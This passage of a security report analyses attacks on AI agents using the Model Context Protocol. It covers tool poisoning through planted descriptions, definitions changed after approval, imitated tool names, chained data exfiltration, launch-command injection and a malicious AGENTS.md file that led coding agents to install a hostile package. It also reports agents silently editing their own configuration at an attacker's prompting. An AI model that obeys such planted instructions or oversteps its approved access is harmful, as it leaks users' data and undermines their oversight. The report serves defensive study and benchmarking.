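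The `requestState` string passes through the client, which could alter it. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement, a server asks whether to delete three files, and the string is a list of those files in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. If a server used such a string and had checked the user's permissions only before asking, a malicious client could add someone else's file to the list. The final rules require servers to treat the string as if an attacker had written it. If it affects access or business logic, the server must protect it, for example with a code computed from a secret key, and reject any altered version.

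A client can still send an unaltered string twice. The Model Context Protocol recommends tying the string to the user and the original request and giving it a short expiry, but these measures do not guarantee single use. A server that issues refunds, for instance, has to record which strings it has already accepted.

Retries can also repeat an action without an attacker. If a tool places an order before requesting delivery information, the retry may place the order again. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, advises developers not to complete a purchase before returning `input_required`.

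The same can happen when a connection breaks. Earlier versions let a client reconnect and collect the missing reply, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires the client to send a new request with a new ID. The server should treat the lost connection as a cancellation, but it may already have placed the order. A retry does no harm if it only fetches an invoice, but a repeated order for hinges leaves the company with double the quantity. The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one order, so the server can recognise a repeat. MCP does not provide one for tool calls, so the tool's developer has to add it.

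### Has enforcement moved to developers?

Kale argues more broadly that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers", but the old protocol mostly did not do the enforcing. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that issuing a session ID was always the server developer's choice. Where developers did use sessions, the flaw in the Python library shows that a session ID did not guarantee that a request came from the right user.

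The new specification also contains firm rules, although they cover some risks better than others.

| Protection | Status in the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| A server that reads the body checks it against the headers | Required |
| Servers question the user only in reply to a client's request | Required |
| Servers protect `requestState` if it affects access or business logic | Required |
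| Servers control access to their tools | Required in general terms |
| Servers check the caller's right to use each state handle | Advice on tool design, not binding |
| HTTP servers follow MCP's authorisation rules | Recommended |
| A person can refuse a tool call | Recommended |

Kale is right about state handles. A general test program can send any server a request with mismatched headers and see whether the server rejects it, but it cannot test handles this way because nothing in the protocol marks a piece of text as a handle. Each server's developer has to write the check and test it. The 3% of surveyed projects that stored application or authentication data under session IDs will have to do this work first, but that figure is weak evidence about future servers, and the survey did not weight projects by how many people use them.

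Kale is also right that a gateway can no longer check a client only at the start of a session. Hefner and Roth likewise require servers to authenticate and authorise every request independently.

The claim that network tools cannot detect the new attacks is weaker, because a handle is in the request body, where a gateway that reads bodies can find and record it. The Agentic AI Foundation considers this an advantage for auditing over state hidden in a session. However, the gateway usually cannot determine who owns the handle, so the server still has to check ownership.

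Kale also gives the example of malicious code in web pages that servers supply for display inside the AI application. This example has little to do with sessions. The pages come from MCP Apps, an optional extension released at the same time.

Before the release, the web security company Akamai credited the revision with ending session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but found new areas where security "depends heavily on implementation quality", according to SecurityWeek. Session hijacking ends only on connections that use the new version, and servers that depend on sessions can stay on the old version until their developers replace those sessions.

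### Tool annotations and optional authorisation

Users soon tire of approving every tool call, so developers look for calls that a host can safely run without asking. Tool annotations seem to offer a way to find them, because a server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or interacting with the outside world.

If a server gives no labels (called annotations) for a tool, the Model Context Protocol has clients assume that the tool may change things, destroy data and reach outside systems, and that repeating a call may have further effects. The labels are only hints. A malicious server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes invoices, and an honest developer may forget to update a label after changing the tool. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

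The furniture maker could reasonably skip approval for tools labelled read-only on an archive server that its own staff wrote and reviewed. Doing the same for any server an employee connects would let unknown developers decide which of their own tools need approval. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, count five proposals for further annotations. These would let honest developers describe their tools more precisely, but dishonest developers could falsify the new annotations too.

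Authorisation is also optional. HTTP servers should follow MCP's authorisation rules, but a server that lets anyone call its tools can still comply with the protocol. Kale cites an April 2026 scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet. Some of them may require a login, so the number of unprotected servers may be lower.

Optional rules make it easier for many kinds of software to adopt the protocol, but they also leave gaps in the libraries that developers build on. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), which examined MCP libraries in several programming languages before the July revision, traces weaknesses in those libraries to optional clauses in the specification. The attacks it describes include silent prompt injection and denial of service. A developer who uses one of these libraries may not know which optional protections it omits.

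## Attacks carried in tool descriptions and tool results

Suppose an employee at the furniture maker connects the purchasing agent to another server, a free currency converter from a public directory. The host fetches the server's tool list and adds the descriptions to the model's input, next to those of the archive and ordering tools. The converter cannot open the archive and holds none of the company's access tokens. But the model processes all the descriptions as one text, so a sentence in the converter's description can change how the model uses the ordering tool.

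For example, the converter's description might include a rule that orders need a different delivery address, supposedly for customs reasons. When the employee asks for 200 hinges, the model calls the company's real ordering tool with the attacker's address, without ever running the converter. The ordering server receives a well-formed request with a valid token from an agent authorized to place orders. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

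Each server's developer writes the descriptions in its tool list. A user with ten servers therefore depends on the honesty of all their developers, even for a task that needs only one server, unless the host loads only the tools for that task.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, found that an effective attack in a tool description combines a condition for when to act, the harmful action and a plausible reason for it. They also tried putting attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, into descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8b, these succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 14% of the time, or 41.8% with the model's reasoning mode on. The difference is probably due to timing. A bare command can work in a tool result because the result arrives just as the model is choosing its next step. The model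 tends to ignore a command that is one line among many in a description, unless something ties it to the user's request.

### Poisoned results, changed definitions and imitated names

An attacker can poison a tool's result even when the server is not malicious, because the attacker only has to get text into something that the tool will read. In the example of the supplier's invoice, the archive server returns the invoice as written, including the hidden line about rivals' prices.

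In another variant, often called a rug pull, a server changes a tool's definition after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with a server that offered a random fact of the day. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts that the server later changed the tool's description so that the agent sent the user's WhatsApp conversations to the attacker's phone number. It sent them through a genuine WhatsApp server that the user had already approved.

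An attacker can also imitate the name of a real server or tool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, give the example of a malicious server called "official-paypal-server" alongside the real "paypal-mcp-server". In the hinge example, a second server could offer its own `get_invoice` tool and return an invoice with altered bank details. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that an attack using a copied name needs no hidden instruction that a keyword filter could find, and that MCP does not require new consent when a definition changes.

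### Reading, collecting and sending

A tool that fetches web pages cannot read private files, and a tool that reads files usually cannot send them anywhere, but an agent connected to both and to an email tool can do all three in sequence. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits such combinations. The attacker posts instructions on a site that the agent is likely to search. One tool brings the post into the model's input, another reads a private file, such as one that holds keys to other services, and a third emails the contents to the attacker. All the tools can come from honest developers, so the attacker need not persuade anyone to install a malicious server.

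To find out how common suitable tools are, the researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public lists. A language model read the tool descriptions, and after manual checks, 5,666 tools looked usable for at least one step of the attack. The researchers then ran these tools in a real AI application and confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools collected. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with a few able to do more than one. About 27% of the servers had at least one confirmed tool, but only two had tools for all three steps.

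The combination need not be rare in practice, because people connect several servers to one agent, but the study did not measure how many users have all three kinds of tool connected. The purchasing agent has all three abilities in its ordinary work, since it reads suppliers' invoices, can open other firms' invoices and sends messages to suppliers. The 8.7% is also not a rate of flaws, because some tools need these abilities to work, as an email tool needs to send email. The true count may be higher, since the researchers could not register for the outside services that about 30% of the servers depend on.

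Zhao, Hou and colleagues then built ten chains from popular tools, nine combining tools from different servers and one using a single Microsoft 365 server. They ran each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor, with automatic approval of tool calls. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain that fetched a web page, read a file and sent it through Gmail worked eight times. One that was meant to leak work plans through the folder names of a music collection never worked, probably because its steps had so little to do with each other. The Microsoft 365 chain, which read a hostile email and then sent old emails to the attacker, worked three times.

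An employee who had to approve each tool call could have stopped some of these attacks, but many people turn approval off. In Anthropic usage statistics that the researchers cite, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent run without asking.

### What the early experiments measured

Most of the large experiments on tool poisoning used models from 2024 and 2025. The scores are now out of date, but the comparisons within each experiment are still informative.

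Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 353 tools on 45 live MCP servers. In each test, they added one poisoned description to a server's real tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which call it proposed. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

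Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the instruction. The most successful attacks changed one value in a call the user wanted, as in the hinge order with the wrong address. These worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks that added an extra call to a related task. A wrong address is harder for both people and models to notice than an unexpected tool call.

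The host application can matter as much as the model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues built malicious servers for 12 categories of attack. They tested six categories on ten combinations of host and model, and four more on six of those combinations, making 15 attempts per category on each combination. Attacks in six of these ten categories succeeded every time. Five of the six are weak evidence about the model, because the harm came from a server's own code or launch settings. In the sixth, every model passed malicious content from a tool result on to the user.

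Attacks using poisoned tool names and descriptions succeeded 89.3% of the time on average, but against GPT-4o they succeeded in every run in a host called fast-agent and in no run in Cursor. Giving fast-agent Cursor's system prompt cut GPT-4o's rate there from 100% to 6.7%. Copying that prompt would not be a reliable defence, though, because the attacks succeeded every time against Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 in Cursor.

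In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 17 types of attack on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings. They tried each attack 15 times. The table gives the success rates for the types that concern tool descriptions and outside text.

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
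| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated tool name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Definition changed after approval | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Tool shadowing (one tool interferes with the use of another) | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |

GPT-4.1 refused none of the attempts behind OpenAI's 0% success rate. Yang and colleagues class an attack that neither succeeds nor is refused as an execution error, such as a missing file. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attack broke down before it properly tested the model's resistance.

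Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, checked the record of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's account. They tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano) on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. Over 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% of attacks succeeded. Tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of runs, malicious servers in 34.5%, and instructions hidden in images in 38.7%. Attacks that combined several techniques succeeded less often than simple ones (27.3% against 36.5%), presumably because more steps had to go right.

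Hao and Tan also tried to protect the servers by rewriting descriptions, restricting destinations and checking sensitive values before acting. These changes took an average of 27 lines of code. Attack success fell from 33.3% to 0% in a set of email tests and from 75% to 50% in the cryptocurrency task, but rose from 8.3% to 25% in the document task. The rise may be partly due to chance, since each task had only 36 runs, but it is still a good reason to rerun the attacks after a fix.

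### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Tool poisoning succeeded against GPT-4o mini 61.8% of the time in MCPTox and 25% of the time in MCP Pitfall Lab. The rates differ because the two papers used different attacks and counted different things, not because the model became safer.

| Study | What counted as success | What the rate was a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model proposed a harmful call to a legitimate tool | Valid model outputs |
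| *When MCP Servers Attack* | The attack had its intended effect without the host or model blocking it | All attempts |
| Yang and colleagues | The attack broke one of the study's security rules | All attempts, including technical failures |
| *Parasites in the Toolchain* | Private data reached the attacker in at least one of ten attempts | The ten chains tested |
| Hao and Tan | The tool-call record linked the attack to a leak or unauthorised action | Completed runs |

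MCPTox stopped at the proposed tool call, before any host or user could reject it, so its attack success rate may overestimate real harm. But the rate is too low in another respect. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because the attack was supposed to work through a legitimate tool. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, and a user would be unlikely to consider them safe.

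How researchers decide that an attack succeeded can also be a problem. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how a fully reproducible test can still report an outcome that depends partly on the test case's label. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) checks outcomes more directly. Its benchmark runs 32 poisoned tools in isolated containers, and scripts collect the changed files and logs for a person to verify.

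### Do stronger models solve the problem?

In MCPTox, stronger models were often more vulnerable to attack. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for every Qwen3 model, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that better models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Model size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

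Some later models resist some attacks better. Zhao, Hou and colleagues tried their web page, file and email attack chain on several models in five applications. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, but 53 of 75 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The application also mattered, since nine of the 12 attempts that succeeded against GPT-4.1 were in OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found that only one of 43 prompt injection attacks (2.3%) succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra with no added defence, although the 95% confidence interval for a sample this small reaches about 12%. With so few successes, the test could not show which added defence was best. One of them, a second model that judged each call, stopped no more attacks and led to 11.5% of legitimate requests being rejected.

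*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) ran a broader test in July 2026, with 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in 12 agent development kits. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, report its overall attack success rate as 22.9% without defences in the kits. The rate was 24.1% in LlamaIndex, 23.4% in both Google's Agent Development Kit and Haystack, 16.6% in Pydantic AI and only 4.6% in AG2. The models ranged from very resistant to very susceptible, so the average does not estimate the rate for the most resistant ones.

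The type of attack explains much of the disagreement. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks through WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. It compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of the attacks relied on a persuasive description. Three of these had a lower average success rate on the newer models, and two had the same rate, including one that failed on both groups. Two other attacks only needed the malicious tool to be present. They worked every time on the older models, and 94% and 100% of the time on the newer ones.

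A better model can learn that a currency converter shouldn't set delivery addresses. But if two servers offer a `get_invoice` tool with equally sensible descriptions, even a better model can't determine from the text which one belongs to the company. Ordinary code in the host can check which server each tool came from and reserve the name for the company's archive server.

Real attackers can also adapt, whereas Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks followed fixed patterns and were not tuned against any defence. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes ToolHijacker, which optimises the wording of a poisoned tool description. A model that resists a benchmark's fixed wording may still follow wording that an attacker has found by trying thousands of variations.

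### Scanning and pinning definitions

A scanner checks tool descriptions before the model receives them. It can search for invisible characters, commands aimed at the model, mentions of other tools or requests for passwords. Alfred and Bob, who run about ten MCP servers, built one that caught all 20 poisoned tools they planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. They concede that it could miss an attack written in plain language with no web address and no obvious mention of secrets. The rule about delivery addresses would be one such attack.

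Scanners did much worse in a harder test. Zhao, Liu and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their categories, and ran two popular scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan flagged only four. That figure is a little unfair to mcp-scan, which concentrates on tool descriptions, because many of the servers did their harm elsewhere. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to inspect code and settings, found all ten servers with malicious startup code but only four of the ten with poisoned tool metadata. It took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server. Running mcp-scan is also risky because it has to start a server to read its tools, and any malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes.

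An attacker can also split an instruction across several tool descriptions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* describes an attack called ShareLock that does this. A scanner that checks each description separately might find nothing wrong.

Pinning detects changes to a tool after a user has approved it. At approval, the host stores a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name, description and input schema. If any of these change, so does the hash, and the host can block the tool until someone reviews it. This would have caught the new description in the WhatsApp demonstration. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so the protection depends on someone reading the new text before approving it.

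| Attack | Scanning descriptions | Pinning definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Catches some wordings | Misses it if it was there at first approval |
| Poisoned result | Misses it | Misses it |
| Definition changed after approval | Catches it if the new text looks suspicious | Catches it |
| Imitated name | Misses it without a separate check on names | Flags a new tool, but not which tool is genuine |

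Neither method shows what a tool's code does. A server can replace the code without changing the tool's description, and the hash will still match. *Weighing the Envelope* mentions one answer, a system called TRUSTDESC that ignores the developer's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. This requires access to the code, which users of someone else's remote server usually don't have.

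Checks that run during a conversation can cover tool results as well, but the two that Yang and colleagues tested stopped an average of only 17.9% and 28.9% of the attacks each covered. The more successful check did not cover tool poisoning, and the other stopped it only 4.4% of the time.

A fixed check on the hinge order, like the earlier rule about approved suppliers, is more dependable than any of these. An ordering server that accepts only the company's own delivery addresses would reject the attacker's address. Restrictions of this kind were part of the fix in Hao and Tan's email tests, which suggest that they can work well. But such checks can enforce only rules that someone can write down in advance, and an attacker may still find a harmful order that satisfies them.

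### Tools from web pages

WebMCP makes it harder to vet tools in advance, because an agent may come across new ones on any page it visits. The agent may also be working in a browser where the user is logged in to email or a bank. Google (2026) warns developers of agents for its Chrome browser that websites may hide instructions in tool definitions, and that tools on honest websites may return hostile text from third parties, such as user comments. It says it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself".

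Its advice combines fixed rules with checks by other models. The agent should interact only with sites relevant to the user's task, reject tool results above a set length and ask the user to confirm actions. A classifier can scan definitions and results for injected instructions. A second model can compare each proposed call with the user's request. This model does not read the outside text, so hostile text that misled the agent never reaches it.

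Google also recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise. This part of the advice is weaker because a malicious site, like a malicious MCP server, can supply false labels.

In its guidance for websites, Google (2026) asks developers to label tools that return outside content or take actions with serious consequences, such as booking travel. An agent on a site it has no reason to trust should decide whether to ask the user first based on what it is about to send and where.

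## Unsafe launch commands, servers and packages

A malicious local MCP server can do harm before the model reads anything from it, because the host runs the server as a program on the user's computer. This differs from a poisoned tool description, which does harm only if the model follows it.

The host finds out what to run from a configuration file. PolicyLayer's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* gives a typical entry, for a server that reads files:

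```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "/data"]
    }
  }
}
```

`npx` fetches a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, and runs it. `-y` skips the install confirmation, and `/data` is the folder the server should work in. The host's MCP library passes this command to the operating system, which starts the program, normally with the user's permissions.

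In this sequence, the client does not check that the program is an MCP server before running it. If the entry contained a command that deletes files, the command would delete them before the client reported that it could not connect. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) also recommends restarting a server that exits unexpectedly, so a harmful command may run more than once.

Anyone who can change `command` or `args` can therefore run whatever the user could run, including a program that copies saved passwords. The `/data` argument offers no protection, because a malicious program can ignore it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server can run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the library's local transport "is not a sandbox".

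### The dispute over launch commands

*Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published by the security company OX Security on 15 April 2026, calls this design a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in Anthropic's official MCP libraries for every supported programming language.

The design is harmless when a developer writes the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* contrasts an application that always launches the developer's `myapp.py` with one that launches any command a user types into a form. The library accepts both without a warning.

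Most of the affected products had a settings page or an interface that accepted any launch command. Upsonic and Flowise allowed only certain programs, such as `npx`, but `npx -c` runs any command given after it. Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote servers on their settings pages, but their back-end code still accepted local launch commands, so OX edited the request before it reached the back end. In the code editor Windsurf, text from a hostile website led the model to change the configuration file.

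The table draws on OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and the April announcement. Some products may have changed since OX compiled its lists.

| Product | CVE number | What the attacker needs | Response OX lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | A victim who opens a malicious web page | No fix |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A login | Fix in version 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Access to the settings page | No fix |
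| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | A login | No fix |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Access to the web interface | No fix |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | An account, open to anyone | Fix |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network access | No fix |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Access to the management page | No fix |
| Langflow | None | Network access | Acknowledgement after two months |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Control of a task's MCP settings | Warning to users |
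| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Access to the MCP settings | No fix |
| Letta | None | A login and an altered request | Fix on its own website |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | An altered request | Fix on its own website |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Hostile text that the model reads | No fix |

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking the input. The maintainers of LangChain's MCP adapters, FastMCP, NVIDIA's agent toolkit and several coding tools also rejected OX's reports. Some vendors replied that their products exist to let users run code, while others replied that their library only carries messages or that the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

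OX had proposed two changes to the libraries. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users pick from them, or they could set a flag called `allow_unsafe_command_execution` to show that they accepted the risk. OX claims that a change to the libraries would have protected every downstream project at once.

That claim is too strong. The Flowise case shows that a list of permitted programs is not enough, and even without the `-c` option, `npx` can download and run any package on npm. A list of complete commands would work better, but the maker of a general-purpose host cannot know which servers people will want. The flag would block nothing once a developer had set it, but developers would have learned from it that the function can run any command, which the developers of many of these 14 products had apparently overlooked.

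### Measured exposure and estimates

OX ran commands on six live platforms. It also found 915 Langflow installations through Shodan, a search engine for machines reachable from the internet. Its wider figure of more than 7,000 is for publicly accessible servers, and OX did not report breaking into each one.

OX estimated the figure of 200,000 by extrapolating from the 7,000 servers in its scan, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX wrote "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total", but PolicyLayer's page changes this to roughly 200,000 "publicly reachable servers", almost thirty times the number the scan found.

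The 150 million figure is for downloads of MCP libraries. Like the other MCP download figures, it includes repeated automatic installations and downloads for applications that only launch commands their developers wrote. It indicates how widely a change to the libraries would spread, but not how many computers an attacker could take over.

### Who has to prevent the attack

Cantina, another security company, places the trust boundary at the command fields and sees a problem in any product that lets a model, a user's input or a writable file influence them. Who should guard that boundary depends on who chooses the command and whose computer runs it.

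Anthropic's answer is reasonable when an employee types a launch command into a desktop application, since the employee could have typed the same command into a terminal. It is less convincing when the employee clicks an "install" link and never sees the command. For such links, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires the host to show the complete command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. Delimarsky concedes that users may approve a malicious command anyway. The dialog also shows a package's name but not its code, which few users will read.

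Local users can also be attacked without installing anything, through flaws that only the programs' developers can fix. In GPT Researcher, a malicious page in the victim's browser could start a command on the same laptop. MCP's guidance describes an attack with more steps, which uses a local proxy that starts servers on a client's behalf. A malicious server supplies a login address that contains JavaScript, and the client opens it without checking it. The script then steals the client's token for the proxy and uses it to request any command. To prevent this, MCP requires clients to reject login addresses that are not ordinary web addresses.

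On a hosted service, the person who enters the command doesn't own the computer that runs it. A Letta customer, for example, may configure an agent but has no right to run programs on Letta's servers. The library has no way to identify who typed the command, so Anthropic is right that the service has to check, although OX fairly complains that nothing in the library alerted developers to the danger. A service can accept only remote servers, or offer a fixed list of complete commands and run them in containers that hold no other customer's data.

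With a coding tool, the user owns the computer, but the model may be able to edit the configuration. In the Windsurf attack, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website. The site then served different content to Windsurf, including an instruction to add a server to the configuration file. Windsurf made the change without showing the user and launched the server. OX calls this "zero-click", although the victim had to copy the prompt.

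Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one approval before such a change, so their makers did not consider it a vulnerability. But OX found that users could approve the change without knowing what the new configuration would do. The tool's maker is mainly responsible here, and can block the model's access to the file or show the user the exact command before it runs.

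Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that once a user has approved a project folder, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI may load changed settings without asking again. An attacker who takes over a team member's account could add a launch command to a shared project and wait for the rest of the team to open it. Mindgard recommends tying approval to the content instead of the folder, much as pinning ties approval to a tool's definition.

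### From the author to an automatic update

A launch command can start malicious code even if it is exactly what the user intended. The entry for the file server names a package but no version, so `npx` may run a release published after the user approved the command.

An MCP server can be unsafe because its author is malicious or has lost control of an npm account. It can also be unsafe because of a package it depends on, since most servers rely on other people's code. Glasp reports that Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-spreading program, infected 796 npm packages with a combined 132 million monthly downloads. An MCP server could pull in one of those packages even if its author did nothing wrong.

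Developers list their servers in directories where users look for tools. OX submitted a malicious test entry to 11 directories, and nine accepted it, so a listing is weak evidence that anyone has examined the code. OX recommends installing only from verified sources such as GitHub's official registry, which is sensible only to the extent that the source actually verifies its entries. Some directories also host servers for developers. Glasp describes a flaw in one of them, Smithery, that exposed the deployment credentials of more than 3,000 hosted applications. An attacker with such credentials may be able to replace a server's code without access to the developer's account.

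A package that was safe when installed can become malicious through an update. Corgea, a security company, lists a poisoned MCP package for Postmark, an email delivery service, among 2025 incidents. An email server has access to every message it sends, so a malicious version could copy them all without the agent making an unusual tool call. Neither an employee approving calls nor a scanner reading tool descriptions would detect the copying.

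Naming an exact version in the configuration prevents silent updates, but it also holds back security fixes. The furniture maker could keep its own copies of approved packages and replace them only after reviewing the changes. Glasp also suggests the npm option `--ignore-scripts`, which blocks code that a package would run during installation. The option does not block the server's own code once the host launches the server.

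A sandbox limits the damage from an update that nobody has reviewed. The currency converter needs to contact only one website, for exchange rates, and does not need the user's files. If the host restricts it to that website and blocks access to files, a malicious update cannot read the invoices. A sandbox helps less with the archive server, which has to read the invoices to do its job.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

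Coding agents can install packages themselves, and they take instructions from files as well as from users. Many look for a file called `AGENTS.md` in the folder where they start. Developers use this file to give agents guidance on a project, such as how to run its tests.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, most of its 13 kilobytes looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it told the agent to set up tools before starting the user's task, which meant installing a malicious npm package called `function-color`. The agent tried, but Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. The package is no longer on npm.

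When Forever tested the method, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, and similar files also hijacked Claude Code. About half of Forever's customers had given attackers this opportunity by starting a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times.

Forever warns that a website can put such a file on a visitor's computer without a click, and it demonstrated this in its own tests. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that Forever could not determine how the customer's file had arrived. The case therefore shows that someone wrote a malicious instruction file and that an agent began to follow it, but not that attackers are already delivering these files through websites.

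A tool can read an instruction file without following everything in it, although Forever argues that vendors cannot simply patch the problem because agents are meant to read these files. The tool could ask the user before installing any package, or ignore an instruction file until the user has approved its contents, as Mindgard suggests for project settings. David advises users to treat instruction files like code and never to start an agent in the Downloads folder. If an agent has permission to edit its own configuration, following a stranger's file could also lead it to add a server there, as the model did in Windsurf.

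### Ordinary input flaws behind a model

Honest developers also make mistakes that attackers can use. Suppose the archive server finds an invoice by joining the folder `/archive/invoices/`, the supplier's name and the month. A supplier writes in an invoice that its account name is now `../payroll`. The model passes that name to `get_invoice`, which accepts it because the input schema only requires text. Because `..` means "go up one folder", the server opens a payroll file instead.

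This flaw, called path traversal, is much older than language models. The supplier would once have needed a way to send requests to the archive, but now only has to get text to the model, which fills in the request and sends it with a valid access token. The reliable fix is still for the server to work out the file's final location and refuse to open anything outside the invoice folder.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in public vulnerability records and the issue pages of 100 popular server projects. Their paper, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, describes 53 flaws in 45 servers. In 43 of them, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or querying a database. The most common type, with 27 cases, was command injection, in which part of the input runs as an operating system command.

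Developers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw, and four of the 41 fixes that the researchers examined left the flaw exploitable. One of those four fixes was for Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text. The server fetched any address the model supplied, including addresses inside the company's network. The developer blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could get around the check.

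These cases come from known reports, so they do not show how common such flaws are. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 600 to 1,650 of more than 19,000 server repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain exploitable flaws. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that its AI system flagged were exploitable, so an unchecked count would have been far too high. The estimate gives a forgotten hobby project the same weight as a widely used server.

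### Warnings in tool descriptions

Because fixes are slow, Shi and colleagues tried to stop the model from sending dangerous values. Their system, SpellSmith, adds warnings to tool descriptions without changing the server's code. It reads each tool's name, description and input schema to predict which values an attacker might misuse. For `get_invoice`, the warning might tell the model to reject supplier names that contain a file path. Before each call, SpellSmith also prompts the model to reconsider the user's request, the chosen tool and the values, a step the paper calls reflection.

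The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on the known flaws and disguised many of them with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. They tested only GPT-4o. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
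| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The fall from 56.61% to 0.04% compares no defence with both defences together. Reflection alone accounts for most of the fall. The percentages are consistent with three attempts at each prompt, which would make 0.04% a single success in 2,376 attempts.

Warning the model about the wrong flaw worked better than a general warning, and almost as well as warning it about the right flaw. This suggests that a specific warning makes the model more cautious in general, whether or not it understands the danger. Such caution could also make it refuse legitimate work. The experiment could not measure this because it included no ordinary requests, so a model that refused every call would have scored 0%.

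The attacks also came through the user's prompt, so the results may not apply to an instruction hidden in an invoice. Newer models may respond differently to the same warnings. Reflection also requires extra processing by the model around each tool call.

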